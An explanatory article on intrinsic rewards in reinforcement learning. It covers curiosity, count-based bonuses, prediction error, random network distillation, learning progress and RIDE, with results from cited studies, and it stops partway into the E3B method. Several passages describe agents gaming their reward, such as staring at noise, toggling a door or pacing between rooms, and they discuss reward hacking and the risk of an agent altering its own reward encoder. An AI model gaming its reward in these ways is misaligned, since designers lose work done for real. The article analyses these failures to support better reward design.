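# Intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning agents: curiosity, empowerment and drift from the intended goal

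## What an intrinsic reward is and why agents are given one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. In most applications the reward measures success at a task that people want done, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. An intrinsic reward is instead computed from the program's own observations, predictions or options, without reference to the task. For instance, a program might earn reward whenever it sees something it failed to predict. Researchers add intrinsic rewards mainly to make a program explore when the task itself gives little feedback. These rewards also give the program a second goal, and pursuing it can lead the program away from the task.

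### The learning loop

A small robot moves through a maze that holds a single prize. At each time step, the robot is in a state, here the square it occupies, and takes an action, here a move north, south, east or west. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is 1 if the new square holds the prize and 0 otherwise. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The usual formal description of this setup is the Markov decision process. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) defines it by its states, its actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, the reward function and the distribution of starting states.

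The agent's objective is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a prize that arrives as r₃₀ contributes about 0.74 to the return, and one that arrives as r₂₀₀ only about 0.13. The robot therefore gets a higher return by taking a short route, even without an explicit rule about distance.

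Many algorithms learn to predict the return from each state and adjust the policy towards states with higher predictions. Once the robot has found the prize, the prediction for the neighbouring square rises. On later runs, the predictions for earlier squares rise in turn, back towards the entrance. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with animal learning, where a stimulus that reliably precedes food becomes rewarding in its own right.

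### Why one prize teaches so little

All of this depends on the robot finding the prize once. Until then every reward is zero, so a run that ends two squares short of the prize gets the same reward as one spent bumping into a wall, and the robot can only move at random. If success takes twenty particular moves in a row, and the robot picks each at random from four directions, about one attempt in a trillion succeeds. The odds are better in a real maze, because the robot can wander and double back, but they still fall quickly as the route gets longer.

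In 2022, Aubret and colleagues judged that deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies or predictions with neural networks, mostly failed when rewards were sparse. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, still call sparse reward a fundamental challenge. The classical way to explore is to take occasional random actions, but this does not favour one untried action over another, and it becomes less efficient as the agent's observations grow more detailed.

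Designers can respond by making the task reward denser, for example by having it rise as the agent gets closer to the goal (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In a maze, however, rewarding straight-line closeness would draw the robot into a dead end beside the prize, and the designers would have to know the maze already to measure distance along its paths. Yu and colleagues also warn that a badly made reward function can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

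The alternative is to leave the task reward alone and add a second term:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward for the task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. In the maze, r_int could be a bonus that is large on the first visit to a square and shrinks with every return. The robot now gets feedback at each step. Because new squares give a larger bonus, it works its way outward until it reaches the prize, and by then much of the bonus has faded.

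In practice, designers usually fix β by hand after trying several values. Nguyen and Nguyen report that performance is highly sensitive to this choice and that the best weight varies between environments and stages of training. The robot stays stuck near the entrance if β is too small, and the bonus can distract it from the prize if β is too large. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a bonus that does not fade may also bias the final policy away from the best solution to the task.

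A simulated foraging experiment illustrates how much the second term can contribute. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent in a grid of nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could detect a worm only from the same square. Each run lasted 10,000 steps.

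| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating plus a bonus for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The agent ate most when the bonus had a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, so the bonus dominated its reward.

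The set-up favoured this result in two ways. The agent planned with a faulty model of its world, so it expected food where it had eaten before and got stuck unless it had a reason to look elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also chose the weights by searching for the pair that got the agent the most worms. The experiment therefore shows what a bonus can do when someone has fitted it to the task and to the agent's weaknesses. Singh and colleagues regard compensating for such weaknesses as a major function of intrinsic reward.

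### Origins of the idea

The term comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward, and he called their behaviour intrinsically motivated. The finding was hard to reconcile with Clark Hull's drive theory, then very influential, which traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. In other experiments, rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar spaces, and monkeys pressed bars to look out of a window. Barto writes that learned association could not easily explain this, because a learned reward stops motivating an animal unless it is regularly paired with the original one, while the chance to explore remains rewarding.

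Psychologists then disagreed about what the animals were seeking. Daniel Berlyne stressed novelty, surprise and complexity. In a 1959 paper, Robert White stressed competence, meaning effective interaction with the surroundings. Computer scientists later took up both ideas.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, which in his system was a network that predicted the next input from the current input and action. In an earlier design, he had rewarded the system for wrong predictions. As the model learned, the errors shrank, the reward fell and the system moved on, which he compared to boredom. But random parts of the world never become predictable, so they remained a permanent source of reward. The 1991 version instead rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions, and added this curiosity reward to the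 external reward. In an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber measured the model's accuracy, not success at a separate task.

Barto, Singh and their co-workers followed White in papers from 2004 and 2005, where they used intrinsic reward to build a stock of reusable skills that an agent could later combine to solve particular problems. Barto contrasts this with Schmidhuber's approach. He thinks control must have mattered more than prediction in the evolution of cognition, and that prediction is useful because it helps an animal to control things or prepare for them. He concedes that Schmidhuber would argue the reverse, that control results from behaviour aimed at better predictions, and he leaves the question open.

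*How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) sorted the many existing proposals into three classes. Knowledge-based models compare what a robot expected with what it observed. Competence-based models compare the goals a robot set for itself with what it achieved. Morphological models, a smaller class, use only the relations among signals that arrive together, such as a sound that coincides with a movement.

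### What is intrinsic about it

*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, a 2025 work on exploration, describes the intrinsic term as "generated by the agent". This is accurate only in the sense that the robot's software records visits and calculates the bonus, without a person scoring each move. People, not the agent, chose to reward new squares, wrote the formula, decided what counts as a visit and set β.

Barto notes that in reinforcement learning the word "agent" properly refers to the component that learns from reward, not to the whole robot or animal. The critic, a separate component inside the body, calculates the reward. On this view, every reward signal an animal receives arises within the animal, including the one that follows a meal, since food has to act on a nervous system before it can reinforce anything. The location of the source therefore cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward.

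Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the same point with a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. One who works because it may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. Only the child who enjoys the problems has an intrinsic motive. For machines, they define intrinsic motivation without reference to enjoyment, as motivation that depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. Seeking surprising situations of any kind therefore counts as intrinsic, but seeking food or water does not, because the robot's designers must first specify which signal stands for food.

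Singh and colleagues doubt that any such line can be sharp, based on a second experiment. An agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes. Closed boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and ranked them by how much the agents ate. The best ones rewarded eating, but also scored a half-opened box above the other states in which the agent was hungry. In one version, there was no food during the first half of the agent's life. Agents with the best reward function spent that time opening boxes, and could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time and eat less.

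Singh and colleagues conclude from this that there are "no hard and fast features" that distinguish the two kinds of reward in computational terms. The rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they contribute to success. Eating contributes at once, while opening boxes contributes through a longer chain of events. A reward for half-open boxes fails Oudeyer and Kaplan's test because it presupposes that some signal means "box", but Singh and colleagues present it as an intrinsic reward for play. The foraging bonus for untried actions is intrinsic on both accounts.

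For artificial agents, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can still be distinguished in practice, because the designers know which term they wrote to score the task. In the standard setup, however, the learning algorithm receives only the sum r, so a point of reward strengthens behaviour in the same way whichever term it came from.

### Measuring information in bits

Many intrinsic rewards rely on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

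H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup and a lamp signals which side is up. If the lamp is always right, it removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If it is right nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A lamp that is right half the time carries no information about the coin. The measure is symmetric, so an observer learns as much about the lamp from seeing the coin as about the coin from seeing the lamp.

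For an agent, let X be the action it takes and Y what it observes afterwards. High mutual information then means that different actions lead to recognisably different results.

### Three families of signal

Curiosity rewards are high when the agent meets something new or surprising, or when it learns. Impact rewards are high when an action greatly changes the agent's representation of its surroundings. Empowerment rewards are high in states where the agent's actions could most influence what it observes later.

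Maximising one of these signals does not guarantee the most informative experience, even though researchers introduced many of them to improve exploration. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* using a simple machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping its display on. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. Inspection yields strictly more evidence, because an agent that knows the rule can simulate the display, while no finite period of silence shows whether the alarm will ever ring.

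Yet the policies that maximise a standard reward for rarely seen observations skip the inspection if the run is at least 64 steps long. Policies that maximise a reward for surprise also skip it. Empowerment favours the display too, because the choice of button determines one bit of what appears on it. These results describe the policies that score highest under each reward, but an agent still in training may try the inspection and gather evidence that its final policy would never collect.

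## Curiosity: rewards for surprise, novelty and learning

The maze robot's bonus for new squares is the simplest kind of curiosity reward. One formula for it relies on a table of how often the robot has visited each state:

r_int = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that some researchers have used the steeper 1/N(s) instead.

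The table only helps if the agent returns to exactly the same state. A robot with a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so almost every state would have a count of one. Pseudo-counts instead come from a statistical model that estimates how common each image is among those the agent has seen. A new image can then have a count above zero because it resembles earlier ones.

### Prediction error in a learned feature space

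Prediction error is another measure of unfamiliarity. A network called the forward model predicts what the agent will observe after an action, and the agent's reward is the size of the error. The error tends to be small in places the network has trained on, so the reward draws the agent towards less familiar ones.

With camera images, it matters a great deal what the network has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict every pixel, so the error stays high, although the leaves make no difference to anything the agent does. Pathak and colleagues wanted the predictions to cover only what the agent can control or what can affect it. Their intrinsic curiosity module works in four steps:

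1. An encoder turns each input s_t into a list of 288 numbers, the features φ(s_t).
2. An inverse model receives the features from before and after an action, φ(s_t) and φ(s_t+1), and guesses which action a_t the agent took. Its mistakes also train the encoder.
3. A forward model receives φ(s_t) and a_t and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_t+1).
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward:

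r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s_t+1) − φ(s_t+1)‖²

The constant η scales the intrinsic reward. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so they do not help the inverse model predict the action, and training does not push the encoder to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was 1 point for finding a vest. When the agent started at least 270 steps from the vest, it always found it with the module and never without curiosity. From 350 steps away, the agent found the vest in 66% of runs with the module and in none with a version that predicted raw pixels. Each method was run three times, so 66% probably means two successes. When white noise covered 40% of the agent's view, the agent with the module still achieved a perfect score from the nearer starting point, while the pixel version did much worse than before.

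As in Schmidhuber's first system, the reward fades as the model improves. This is useful when there is also a task reward, which then dominates, but an agent rewarded only for curiosity can be left with nothing to learn from. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with the curiosity reward alone. It crossed more than 30% of the level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. On the unseen third level, the same policy covered an average distance of 319, but after further curiosity training there, the distance fell to 97. The agent could not get past a difficult spot and could already predict everything leading up to it, so it earned almost no reward and its policy deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

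### What agents do with curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. Agents using features from an inverse model scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%.

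In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing all lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore earned more curiosity reward by staying alive, and it also scored points. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

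In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward often rises with the game score because designers use new things to see to lead players onward. If so, the results are weak evidence about environments without this design.

### The noisy-TV problem

A television showing static is the usual example of the flaw in Schmidhuber's first system. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching the screen because it never learns to predict the next picture.

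The surprise of an event to which the model gave probability p is −log₂ p bits. Even a perfect model can only reduce the average surprise to the entropy of what happens next. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore gets 1 bit from every flip of a fair coin, however many it has seen, but soon gets nothing from a door that always opens the same way. Prediction error includes both epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which remains.

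*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that count-based methods reliably avoided noisy TVs in small grid worlds, but that counting visits is not feasible in many environments with a large number of distinct states. Pathak and colleagues add that counting can also reward an agent for watching static, since every new picture of static looks like a new state.

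The inverse model removes noise that has nothing to do with the agent's actions, but an agent can also cause noise itself. To test this in their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used a nine-room maze with a single task reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel.

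The television slowed learning drastically with either inverse-model or random features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained long enough. The inverse model offers little protection because a change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button. The encoder can therefore keep information about the screen, but the forward model cannot predict which channel comes next. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls this action-triggered noise, as opposed to noise already present in the surroundings.

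Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen the problem in their game experiments. They did see it in their next study, in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would carry it into the next room. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

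### Error against a fixed random network

Burda and colleagues' remedy, random network distillation, gives the agent a prediction problem without randomness. A target network f receives random weights at the start and never changes. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation x, and its error is the reward:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but the error is useful because a neural network usually imitates the target better on observations similar to its training data. The method therefore works much like a visit count, without storing a table of counts.

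Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict correctly, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first cause indicates that something is new. Random network distillation removes the second cause, because the same observation always has the same answer, and the third, because the predictor network can be large enough to represent the target network.

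The table gives average final scores on six Atari games with rare rewards.

| Game | No curiosity reward | Error in predicting the next observation | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
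| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The gains were large in three games and small or absent in the others. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely finished the first level, which required saving two of its four keys for the last two doors, although opening nearer doors gave an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps with short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that span a whole level. Agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach.

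The method is still vulnerable to noise at first, because each picture of static is a new input and the second network needs many examples before its error on static falls. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* criticises this and similar methods for needing so much data that noise dominates early exploration. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that bonuses can be inconsistent. It draws the target outputs from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that different states are independent, which may not hold when states resemble each other.

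### Learning progress and information gain

In its simplest form, learning progress, the idea behind Schmidhuber's 1991 system, compares the model's error on a transition before and after training on it:

r_int = error before update − error after update

Information gain measures how much an observation changes what the model believes. One version compares the predicted probabilities before the update, p, with those after it, q:

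r_int = Σ p·log₂(p/q)

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing changes. If the model instead has a probability distribution over its parameters, the average information gain about them equals the mutual information between the parameters and the next observation.

A coin shows how information gain differs from surprise. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for heads and gives that estimate the same weight as one observed flip. If the first flip is heads, the estimate rises to 0.75. The surprise is 1 bit and the information gain is about 0.21 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, another head moves the estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505. The surprise is still 1 bit, but the information gain has fallen to about 0.00007 bits. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore have little reason to keep flipping.

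Learning progress is difficult to measure. Training on one random event moves the model's prediction towards that event, so the error on it can fall even though the model has learned nothing that will help next time. Averaging over many events reduces this problem, but the designer must choose how far back to look. Checking whether the model has improved on everything it has seen would mean running it over the whole history at every step. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

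Some newer models learn in context, adapting by reading their history as input, without changing their weights. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues that learning progress cannot, in general, be calculated from such a model's prediction errors, because the calculation requires the model's error on transitions it has already seen.

### A constant, a noisy and a drifting signal

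*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares these rewards in a setting simple enough to work through by hand. At each step, an agent chooses one of four signals to observe, and a separate learner tries to predict each signal. This is a bandit problem because the agent has no places to move between. The first signal is constant. Two others are noise around zero with a variance of 1. The last drifts slowly, changing at each step by a random amount with a variance of 0.1.

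The agent should look at the constant a few times and leave it, look at the noisy signals until it knows their average, and then spend most of its time on the drifting one, which always has something new to learn. Each learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of its latest error. This fraction is the step size. With a step size of 0.25 and a look at the same signal on every step, the long-run average rewards work out as follows:

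| Reward | Constant | Noisy | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0 | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| Fall in average error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the estimate | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Change in the estimate, with a step size of 0.01 for noise | 0 | 0.008 | 0.10 |

An agent rewarded for squared error prefers the noisy signals. One rewarded for the fall in average error has no preference in the long run, because the learner's estimate trails the drifting signal by a steady distance and the average error stops falling. An agent rewarded for change in the estimate, a simple stand-in for information gain, also prefers the noisy signals as long as the learner adjusts to every random jump. It prefers the drifting signal once the learner makes only tiny corrections to its estimates of the noisy ones. A reward based on visit counts doesn't depend on how the signals behave, so the agent samples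 them all equally.

Linke and colleagues tested about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, running each 200 times. With a fixed step size, rewarding either squared error or change in the estimate drew the agent to the noise. They then added a method that lowers the step size when errors keep changing sign, as they do for noise, and keeps it high when errors have the same sign. With this method, agents rewarded for change in the estimate came to favour the drifting signal. Their typical prediction error was 0.108, compared with 0.292 for agents rewarded for squared error.

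Rewards for learning progress were sensitive to their settings. One version compared average errors over two stretches of the recent past. With fixed step sizes, only one of twelve choices for the length and overlap of these stretches produced the desired behaviour, and none did with adaptive step sizes. Linke and colleagues conclude that simple rewards for the amount of learning work well if the learner stops adjusting when it can make no further progress. This conclusion may not carry over directly to large environments, where the agent must also reach informative places.

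### Newer estimates of progress

Two recent methods train an extra network to evaluate prediction errors. In learning progress monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, this network predicts how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Comparing the current error with that of a single earlier model lacks this guarantee, and can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something. In tests with added noise, agents using learning progress monitoring explored more of a 3D maze than those using competing methods and earned higher task rewards in Atari games.

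*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) adds a network, the critic, that predicts how much error will remain for each state and action once the model has finished learning. The reward is the current error minus this prediction. It therefore reflects how much the model still has to learn, rather than how much it has just learned, as learning progress does. For static, the current error and the predicted remainder become almost equal, so the reward approaches zero. The critic can give useful estimates early in training because judging how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it.

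Bhaskara and Wang derive this reward from the model's improvement on everything the agent has seen, but computing it does not require running the model over that whole history. Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases. The reward equals plain prediction error if the remaining error is taken to be zero, and one-step learning progress if the remaining error is estimated by the error just after an update. In a partly random grid world, their agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents rewarded for prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The grid world was deliberately minimal, so the result does not show that the critic works as well with camera images.

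Another approach trains several forward models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. Noise causes little lasting disagreement because all the models eventually predict the same average. However, Bhaskara and Wang point out that running several models takes much more computation.

Researchers disagree about whether prediction error alone counts as curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, lists four defining features: a model that can learn to predict the environment, updates to that model during interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error lacks the third feature. Such rewards are still used, for example in the robot system in *Learning to See through Action* (2026), which computes curiosity from the errors of a vision model and a world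 model.

### Which reward explores best

The answer depends on the environment and the purpose of exploration, according to *Merits of Curiosity*, a simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025). They generated environments with 100 states, arranged in corridors and rooms. Some rooms were sinks, which were easy to enter but hard to leave. Others were sources, with many exits to distant places. In stochastic rooms, actions led to a random neighbouring state. The agents started with no knowledge of their environment. They used what they had seen to estimate where each action led, and planned with these estimates. In the main comparison, each agent explored 50 environments of each type for 2,000 steps.

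One study compared six rewards, including novelty (a reward for rarely visited states), surprise and information gain. Across 135 environment variants, agents rewarded for information gain did best on average at finding states and building an accurate model of the environment. Agents rewarded for novelty visited the states most evenly.

The ranking could reverse in individual environments. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states when the states formed a single line with many routes back to a sink. It was among the worst in a branching tree of states, because the agent sometimes preferred an action that led to a rarely visited state over one it had never tried.

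Agents seeking surprise reproduced the noisy-TV problem: after learning enough about an environment, they spent a large share of their time in the stochastic room. Early in learning, however, surprise and information gain are hard to tell apart because both are high for untried actions. Gruaz and colleagues calculated both rewards along the path of a randomly moving agent that was still learning and found a correlation of at least 0.87. The rewards differ clearly only once the agent knows its surroundings.

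Information gain has the opposite weakness. It falls to zero once the agent has learned everything, and the agent then moves at random, which is a problem if the world changes. In one test, a task reward appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps, and agents seeking novelty found it fastest on average because they were still visiting every part of the environment. Agents seeking information gain did better when the reward was present from the start, or when they learned its location and could use their model to reach it.

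A weighted sum of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all these measures. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argues that different intrinsic rewards can make up for each other's failures. However, Gruaz and colleagues tested their agents under favourable conditions. The agents had perfect memory and could count every state, and the researchers tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each combination of reward, measure and type of environment. They leave open how the rewards would compare in agents with limited memory or without a model to plan with.

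## Rewards for changing the environment

A curiosity reward depends on what the agent has yet to learn, so opening the same door repeatedly soon earns almost nothing. An impact reward depends on how much an action changes the agent's representation of its surroundings, so opening a familiar door can still earn a reward. The best-known version is *RIDE* (rewarding impact-driven exploration), which Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) designed for environments that a program generates afresh for every episode (one run from start to finish). An agent in such an environment may never see the same state in two episodes, and a bonus for new states gives it little guidance when almost every state is new.

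### How RIDE measures impact

The reward for moving from state s_t to state s_t+1 is

r_int = ‖φ(s_t+1) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_ep(s_t+1)

The numerator is the straight-line distance between the agent's features before and after the action. N_ep is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode, including this visit. If the features change from (0, 2) to (3, 6), the distance is 5. The agent earns 5 if this is its first visit to the new state and 2.5 if it is the fourth.

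The features come from an encoder trained with a forward and an inverse model, as in the intrinsic curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, so they mainly reflect what the agent's actions change. The movement of a clock on the wall should therefore add little to the distance between features. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the distance between raw observations instead, the agent solved none of their tasks.

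They also tested the reward with a version of the noisy TV, a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent chose a particular action. The ball distracted an agent rewarded for prediction error, but RIDE still worked well. The encoder alone may not explain this, since it offers little protection against noise the agent itself triggers. The count in the denominator probably helped. Objects in this environment have only six colours, so an agent that kept changing the ball would soon return to states it had already visited.

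### The toggling door

Without the count, an agent could collect reward indefinitely by alternating between two states with very different features. For example, an agent that toggles a door between open and closed 100 times would earn a total reward of 100 if each change has a distance of 1.

With the count, the first opening earns 1. The door started closed, which counts as one visit to that state, so the first closing earns 1/√2, or about 0.71. The second opening also earns 0.71, and the hundredth change earns 0.14. The hundred changes earn about 25 in total.

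The count therefore weakens the incentive without removing it. The total reward keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of changes, and 10,000 changes would earn about 280. The count also resets every episode, which restores the full reward for the first few changes. An agent with unexplored rooms nearby can earn more by leaving the door, but one with nowhere new to go may still earn the most by toggling it.

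When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the count from the reward, the trained agent went back and forth between two states in a maze of twelve rooms and never visited more than about 10 different states in an episode. With the count, that number rose to about 100 as the agent learned the way to the goal. Without it, the agent could still solve easier mazes, helped by a separate training term that encouraged random actions. An agent rewarded only on the basis of the count solved none of the tasks.

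### Why the reward does not fade with training

Prediction error shrinks as the forward model improves, but the distance between two representations doesn't depend on how well the agent predicted the second one, so it can stay large after the agent has learned what a door does. In the twelve-room maze, the rewards based on prediction error, random network distillation and visit counts fell to very low values early in training. The RIDE reward was still higher than these after 100 million frames.

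*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) includes RIDE among the rewards that vanish given enough experience. This seems inconsistent with RIDE's formula, because the visit count restarts in every episode and the encoder isn't trained to make all states look alike. The reward does shrink within an episode each time the agent returns to the same state.

### Keeping the reward out of the representation

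The RIDE agent has two representations of its surroundings. The policy uses one to choose actions, and the reward formula uses the other. The agent trains the second representation only to reduce the errors of its forward and inverse models, not to increase the intrinsic or task reward.

If training for higher reward could adjust the encoder whose features determine that reward, the agent could earn more without behaving differently. For example, multiplying every feature by ten would make each step earn ten times as much, even though the same doors stayed shut. Raileanu and Rocktäschel therefore prevent this training from changing the encoder, so that a higher reward has to come from different experience. They also tried using a single representation to compute the reward and choose actions, but found it ineffective.

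*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses a similar separation in agents that learn a model of the world and practise inside it. The modules that compute intrinsic rewards read the model's internal state, but their training cannot alter it. An intrinsic reward can affect the model only through the experience the agent later collects. The separation does not prevent all tampering, since an agent may still be able to interfere with the inputs to its reward.

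### Results in MiniGrid and VizDoom

Most of the RIDE experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and receives a task reward only when it completes the task. RIDE needed less experience than the other methods on all the main tasks, and it solved some where the others earned no task reward in more than 100 million frames.

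The researchers also trained agents for 50 million frames without any task reward, in mazes of ten rooms. When the maze was always the same, the RIDE agent reached the tenth room, agents using counts or random network distillation reached the ninth, and the agent rewarded for prediction error reached the sixth. RIDE's advantage was much larger when the maze changed every episode. It still explored all ten rooms, while the others got only as far as the fourth, third and second.

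Doors brought the highest reward. The table gives the average intrinsic reward for each type of action in a maze of seven rooms.

| Reward | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Prediction error | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Under RIDE, opening a door earned 2.7 times as much as moving forward and almost seven times as much as turning. The other two methods rewarded all three about equally. In a harder maze with locked doors and hidden keys, RIDE favored opening doors less strongly. Opening a door earned 0.0005, picking up a ball or a key earned 0.0004, and other actions earned 0.0003.

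The VizDoom test used the nine-room 3D maze from Pathak and colleagues' experiments, with the agent starting 270 steps from the vest. The maze never changed, and RIDE did only as well as their prediction-error reward, which led to success in every run after about 60 million frames. Agents using counts, random network distillation or the task reward alone failed to learn effective policies in the same amount of training.

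### Successors that count differently

Much of the later work concerns the count, which the original formula included as a safeguard. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the count from RIDE and two later methods, NovelD and AGAC. All three then failed to learn on the MiniGrid tasks tested.

NovelD uses random network distillation to measure how familiar a state is. It rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, but only on the agent's first visit to that state in an episode. This rule is stricter than RIDE's. The agent at the door could earn a reward for the first opening, but nothing for the other 99 changes.

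Like other visit counts, an episode count becomes useless when every observation is unique. Henaff and colleagues found this problem in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, where a time counter made each observation unique. The standard version of NovelD failed completely on the two tasks they examined. Counting only the agent's position solved one task, and counting only the game's text messages solved the other, but neither solved both.

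Their replacement, E3B, measures how unusual the current features are compared with those seen earlier in the episode:

r_int = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t)

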